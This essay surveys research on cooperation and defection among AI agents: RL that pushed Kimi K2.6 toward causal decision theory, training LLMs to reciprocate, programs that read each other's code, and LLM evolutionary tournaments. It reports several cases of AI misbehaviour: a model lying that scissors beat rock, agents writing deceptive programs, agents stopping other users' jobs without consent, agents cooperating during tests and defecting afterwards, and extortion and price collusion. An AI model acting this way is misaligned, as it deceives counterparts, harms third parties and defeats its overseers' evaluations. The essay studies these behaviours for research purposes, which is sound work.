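Training a model to defect against its copies might also change what it says about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, tested this on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. Each of the 32 prompts described a single prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of itself reading the same text. In one, two market vendors simultaneously chose whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The prompts avoided words such as "cooperate", "defect" and "twin".

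The model generated 16 answers to each prompt at every step. The researchers scored each answer against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how its score compared with the group's average, as in the second comparison above. In one answer to the market prompt early in training, the model wrote that cutting the price was the dominant choice, but that an identical vendor would make the same decision, and it held its price. Training had converged after 70 steps.

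Most of the prompts appear to have used the payoffs in the table above, but in some, exploiting a cooperator was worth 10 instead of 2. With that payoff, a policy that cooperates with probability q averages 9q − 8q² against its copy, which is highest when q is 9/16. Even selection among whole policies would therefore have favoured defecting almost half the time in those prompts.

The researchers asked the model a thousand times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. They also gave it 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory from an existing benchmark. On 24 of them, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, while 2 answers changed in the opposite direction. Overall, the number of EDT-only answers fell by about a third. Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies.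 Others involved predictors, stag hunts or several parties, so the effect extended well beyond the game in the training prompts.

A likely explanation is that the training reinforces the whole answer, including the reasoning that comes before the choice. Reinforcing defection then also reinforces the dominance argument that led to it, and that argument may turn up in other discussions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this process in general terms, with patterns of computation inside a model gaining influence when the behaviour they cause leads to their selection. It adds that training seldom goes far enough to erase what a model learned from human text. Kimi had presumably read many arguments for CDT before the experiment, so the training only had to make them more prominent.

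The new attitude depended on how the researchers worded their questions. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour taking one box, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no every time, before and after training. The model seems to have become more likely to defend CDT without firmly adopting it.

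The researchers stress that they simplified the environment and chose a design that made the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train released models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with several agents might produce a similar pressure, perhaps over a much longer period, but they expect it could also be weaker and noisier. Developers might easily counteract this pressure by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in practice.

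### Would an evidential reasoner have cooperated?

Defecting against a copy does not always conflict with EDT. As the Kimi study explains, EDT's advice depends on what the model already knows about itself. Suppose it considers every probability of cooperating between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should raise its estimate of that probability to 2/3, and if it defects, it should lower it to 1/3. Since its copy has the same probability, the formula 2q − p gives an expected score of

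- cooperate: 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3
- defect: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so an evidential reasoner defects. The correlation between the copies' choices is only 1/3, and it has to exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be better, the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule. A model that was sure it either always cooperated or always defected would cooperate, while one that had measured its own rate exactly would learn nothing from its choice and defect.

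Some commenters on the study, including one who generally prefers functional decision theory (FDT), thought FDT would probably recommend defection here too. In their view, the training taught Kimi to associate defection with CDT, which has the most straightforward argument for it, but did not include a case that only CDT handles correctly. Other commenters objected that the benchmark compares only EDT and CDT, although Kimi had earlier mostly favored FDT and its relatives.

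### Is falling reward a sign of failure?

The average score fell during the Kimi training because the opponent was the same model and changed along with it. One commenter called this a catastrophic failure, since reinforcement learning is supposed to raise reward. Others replied that the trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent. That is true in the game above, where a defector always gets 1 more than a cooperator would get from the same opponent. The result is still wrong for a developer who wants copies to work well together.

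Commenters suggested *evolution strategies*, a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and favours the changes that lead to high scores. If both copies receive the same change, the method compares whole policies, so it can favour cooperation. Another commenter pointed out that selection also happens between models. If copies of one company's model cooperate and copies of another's don't, the first may achieve more and become more widely used. Developers also select between models when they test a finished model and decide whether to release it. Nobody in the discussion could say whether selection between models would outweigh the selection of answers within each one.

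Developers have a commercial reason to want copies of their own models to coordinate, and one participant thought that they probably already reward teams of copies for their joint results. Released models show no general drift towards CDT. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, which tested the models available in early 2026, cites a 2024 finding that more capable models are more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. One of the benchmark's developers took this as evidence that companies do not yet do much of the training that would favour CDT. But such answers may not reveal a settled preference. Another commenter suspected that models say what they expect people want to hear, and most people who bring up functional decision theory like it.

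### Training language models to cooperate

Defection is the only ratifiable policy in a single game against a copy, but in a repeated game players can reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperation can also be ratifiable. Ordinary training still tends not to produce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models from several families play repeated games against themselves and rewarded each player for its own results. All the models became greedy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, although they had all been more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma before the training.

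In one of the bargaining games, two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one of them and 1 to the other. The roles vary from round to round. If each player demands every coin, they get five each, and a player averages 27.5. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50. Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training a model for this game:

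| Training | Average score against its own kind | Average score against greedy models |
|---|---|---|
| **Own reward only** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of both players' rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models rewarded for the sum cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit, and the greedy models averaged 50.6 against them. Like the people in Dekel and colleagues' model who always prefer to cooperate, they do well only while there are no defectors.

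Advantage Alignment trains models to reciprocate. An action's *advantage* is how much better the player does by taking it than they would do on average from that point. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the player. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the opponent's advantage by the sum of the player's recent advantages. This term reinforces actions that help the opponent when recent rounds have gone well for the player, and actions that hurt the opponent when they have gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained with the term averaged a payoff of 2.96 per round with each other, while models trained without it ended up defecting and averaged 1.0.

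Piche and colleagues then trained new models to do as well as they could against fixed opponents. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to do little reasoning. The players' rock-paper-scissors hands determined who valued the coins more, and the new model learned to take most of the gains, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, new models learned to cooperate, because playing greedily earned them nothing extra.

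The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues used the same settings on a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The training also requires the opponent's rewards, which a developer can access when the opponent is a copy of its own model but may not be able to access when it is a competitor's model.

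Varied opponents can lead to cooperation without a special term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained models far smaller than those behind chatbots on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random, and had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they came to defect when they played only against other learners or received information about their opponent's identity at the start.

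Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Playing against many different strategies teaches a model to adapt to its opponent during the game.
2. A model that adapts is open to extortion. Another learner can make cooperation its best response while still taking the larger share of the payoff.
3. When two models that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the change.

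In Frank's and Gauthier's theories, cooperators benefit from knowing whom they are dealing with. Here, the models defected when the opponent was identified at the start. They no longer had to learn from its moves, so each had little influence over how the other played. The process also depends on many rounds. Copies that play only once have no earlier moves to adapt to, so training them against a variety of opponents would not by itself make them cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

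## Populations of AI agents that can inspect or recognise one another

Selection continues after training. Developers withdraw some models and build on others. Users keep agents that get good results, drop those that don't, and copy the choices of more successful users. Here a type is a model together with its instructions, and its fitness is how widely people use it. This selection compares whole policies, so the way other agents respond to a policy also affects its fitness.

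### Copies, names and track records

Many agents run on the same few AI models, but if they meet at random, the index of assortativity σ is zero however common one model is. They then lack the correlation that helped cooperators in the earlier evolutionary models. The index rises when companies build whole teams from copies of one AI model. If 30% of each agent's interactions are with copies of its own model and the rest are random, σ is 0.3. In the standing prisoner's dilemma, cooperators would then take over only if they started as more than 94% of the population.

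Copies that choose alike can also do badly together when, as at the narrow doorway, they need to act differently from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When one added sentence warned that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road.

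Agents can also recognise each other by name, by track record or by reading code. A model's name is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if its instructions are unknown. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With neutral instructions, all five gave strategies that would sustain cooperation with their own copies in a game without end. When also told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defection, though two sometimes cooperated in the first round. A user can therefore keep a trusted name and change the behaviour with one private sentence, which makes this kind of mimicry very easy. A track record is better evidence, but only about situations like those it covers.

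### Programs that read each other's code

Code is potentially a much stronger sign. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his simplest example, now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the standing game, two CliqueBots get 0.9 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 0.6, because CliqueBot defects. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the two CliqueBots form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

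This cooperation doesn't require repeated play or concern for the other player. It doesn't require evidential reasoning either, because the choice of program causally affects what the opponent does. But it is fragile. If two companies write the same rule in different code, their programs will defect against each other, and so will two versions of one program that differ only by a corrected typo in a comment.

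Later work replaced the test for identical code with a proof about behaviour. A program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious what two DupocBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that they cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Leaving aside the limits on length, the argument has three steps:

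1. Suppose a proof exists that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. Both programs find it and cooperate, so the statement is true.
2. The proof system can carry out step 1 itself. It can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it.

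Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. The same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 1 while CupodBot gets 0. Requiring proof before cooperating is therefore safer than requiring proof before defecting.

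Readable programs can support many outcomes besides full cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a *folk theorem* for these games, by which programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure on her own. In the standing game, one player could submit a program that defects 30% of the time if the other player's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If the other player accepts this, the first averages 0.93 and the second 0.63. That is a bad deal for the second player, but better than the 0.6 she would get if both defected. Visible preferences left the outcome just as open in Herold and Kuzmics's model, where residents could punish anyone they didn't recognise.

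### How much must a program see?

Duclaux and colleagues also put eight programs into a population that followed the replicator equation. A program scored 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. When every program could read the other's code, all the simulated populations ended in full cooperation, usually with a mixture of DupocBot and two more trusting programs.

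Once the defectors are gone, the trusting programs get the same payoff as DupocBot, so selection no longer keeps them rare. In the standing game, a mixture of DupocBots and unconditional cooperators can resist defectors only while DupocBots make up more than a quarter of it. The calculation is the same as for Herold and Kuzmics's residents.

Each program then received only a signal of which program it faced. Transparency was the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. A program cooperated if the probability it put on opponents with which it would cooperate met a threshold. With a threshold of 80% and a signal that reflected how programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough.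 Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

These thresholds depend on the eight programs in the library and on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.

According to a theorem in the same paper, partial transparency is useless if each player can make its program take any action without changing what the opponent observes. The only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are then the ordinary Nash equilibria of the underlying game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing has this weakness if a company examines an agent only on a fixed list of cases and the agent can tell those cases from real ones, because the agent can then cooperate throughout the test and defect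 afterwards. DupocBot avoids the problem by proving what its opponent will do in the actual game, but it is only a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues leave the extension to large neural networks for future work.

### Cooperating with whatever seems similar

An agent may be able to tell roughly how similar an opponent is to itself without being able to prove anything about it. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied this possibility in 2023. In their games, as Duclaux and colleagues describe them, each program receives a single number, which can be noisy, measuring how much it differs from its opponent, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. A simple rule is to cooperate whenever the number is below some threshold.

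For example, suppose two copies playing the standing game each get a reading below the threshold 95% of the time, independently of each other. Against a program that always defects, a copy gets such a reading 30% of the time. Two copies then average about 0.86, slightly less than the 0.9 they would get without false alarms. The defector averages 0.72, and would need to pass as similar more than 65% of the time to do better than the copies. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but defectors would pass as similar more often.

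A similarity measure tolerates small differences better than CliqueBot's test, because correcting a comment in the code barely changes the measured similarity. But a change in behaviour may barely change it either. Suppose that a mutant's opponents cooperate s percentage points less for every percentage point by which she defects more. Near full cooperation, each extra point of defection gains her 0.1 from exploiting a cooperator and loses her 0.9s from the opponent's response, so a little defection benefits her if s is below 1/9. Defecting all the time benefits her if s is below 1/4. With a measure based on code or model weights, s could easily be below these thresholds. Two agents that run on the same model have identical weights, even if one has private instructions to exploit the other.

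### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can take part in such games because they can read and write programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested reading by giving twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code's class names were hidden, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names. The programs were not written to mislead a reader, so the scores may overstate how well these models would detect a disguised defector.

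In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than them. Some of their programs seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. All three groups generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost some payoff to exploitation, but not much. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match. After that they relied more on the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often ending up as variants of tit for tat.

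Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour, payoff-maximising agents took over the population. The experiment used one model and ten runs per pairing. It is weak evidence about the effect of visible code alone, because the agents switched from reading code to reciprocity.

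### Evolutionary tournaments

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied selection among strategies that cannot read each other. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each prompt style, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, which ChatGPT-4o turned into code. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, with a payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

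The population had twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes. Selection worked as follows:

1. Everyone played everyone else, drawing a new strategy of the right attitude for each match.
2. A player chosen with probability proportional to payoff produced a copy, which replaced a player chosen at random.
3. These steps repeated until only one attitude remained.

Without selection, an attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. In a balanced population with four players per attitude, that is 33%. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, aggression would take over 67% of the time.

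*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the design with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when models received the standard prompt. "Errors" means each action had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | Balanced start | Balanced start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
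|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No selection** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Aggression usually did worse than chance because the other strategies retaliated. With GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive strategies averaged about 1.1 per round against cooperative ones, which averaged 3.0 with each other. Even in the population with eight aggressive players, a cooperative player would average about 1.58 at the start and an aggressive one 1.04. Errors made aggression more successful, probably because an accidental defection can set off retaliation and a deliberate one can be mistaken for an accident.

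The prompt also affected how often aggression took over when it started with a majority. In runs without errors, it did so 59% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, compared with 12% under the standard prompt. But the rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 against each other, up from 1.00, so a takeover by them did much less damage. With errors and an aggressive majority, three of the twelve combinations of new model and prompt finished above 67%, all with Google models. Each company's models also turned their own strategies into code, so this need not reflect a difference in how the companies trained them to cooperate.

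These tournaments test repeated play and reciprocity more than visible types. A strategy had access only to its opponent's moves, not its code, attitude or model. Players were also slightly less likely to meet their own kind than under random matching (σ = −1/11), because everyone played everyone but themselves. Cooperation did well because players had a thousand rounds to reward and punish each other, an opportunity that agents making a single deal don't have.

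### One agent each, or one for everyone

Real tasks also involve working out what other people need and who should act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of people who share a resource, and compared using a single agent for the whole group with giving each person a separate agent that could message the others. The four settings were a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a queue of software changes, and group orders or bookings.

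Teams of separate agents usually did worse than a single agent. With the computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while a single agent achieved 64%. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved only 7%. In the group orders and bookings, a single agent fulfilled a particular person's request about twice as often as a team. The gap was smaller in the software queue, where Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value and a single agent achieved 92%.

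Few of these failures look like defection in a prisoner's dilemma. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to read it before ordering. When agents had to read their messages before ordering, 73% of the Opus 5 cases that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Agents that shared a model could still fail to coordinate, though better procedures often fixed the problem.

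In the computing teams, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the transcripts. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who selected agents for the highest total value might favour those that interfere with other users' jobs.

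### What users and developers would favour

Users mostly see what an agent achieves for them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if that user's agent had earned more. The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

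| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paying for a public good** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents and do very well. Another reason is that contributors to the public-good game lose less in small groups. The game doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it equally among the group. A contributor in a group of 4 gets half of it back and so loses 0.5, while one in a group of 64 loses about 0.97.

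The simulated agents were anonymous, so no agent could benefit from a visible commitment. The model also leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, both of which would slow imitation. Its results show what could happen if users copied those with the highest payoffs, and are not observations of real users.

If agents can read each other's commitments, selection may favour cooperation, but it may also favour extortion. For example, a program might defect 30% of the time and threaten to always defect against any opponent that doesn't accept this. Suppose all other programs give in and cooperate with one another, while two extortionists defect against each other. Extortionists then spread until they make up half the population, and everyone averages a payoff of 0.765, instead of the 0.9 they would get without extortionists. Extortionists cannot start to spread if more than one program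 in eleven refuses to give in, because they get only 0.6 against a program that refuses. But the refuser also gets 0.6, when it would get 0.63 by giving in, so users who look only at their own results have a reason to choose an agent that gives in.

Even full cooperation between agents can be harmful if it affects people who are not players in the game. For example, two shops might use pricing agents for which cooperating means keeping prices high. In the standing game, agents that cooperate only with proven cooperators earn each shop 0.3 more than a price war would. If customers lose 0.8, there is a net loss of 0.2, but both shops keep their agents. In the Kimi K2.6 study, training led the market vendors to defect against each other, which would have been good for shoppers.

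Developers could select agents differently from how users do, since they can score a whole team of copies or test how their agents treat outsiders. Scoring the team's joint results favours cooperation within the team but does not discourage its members from harming outsiders. Harm to third parties counts against an agent only if it affects the people who choose which agents to keep, for instance through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.
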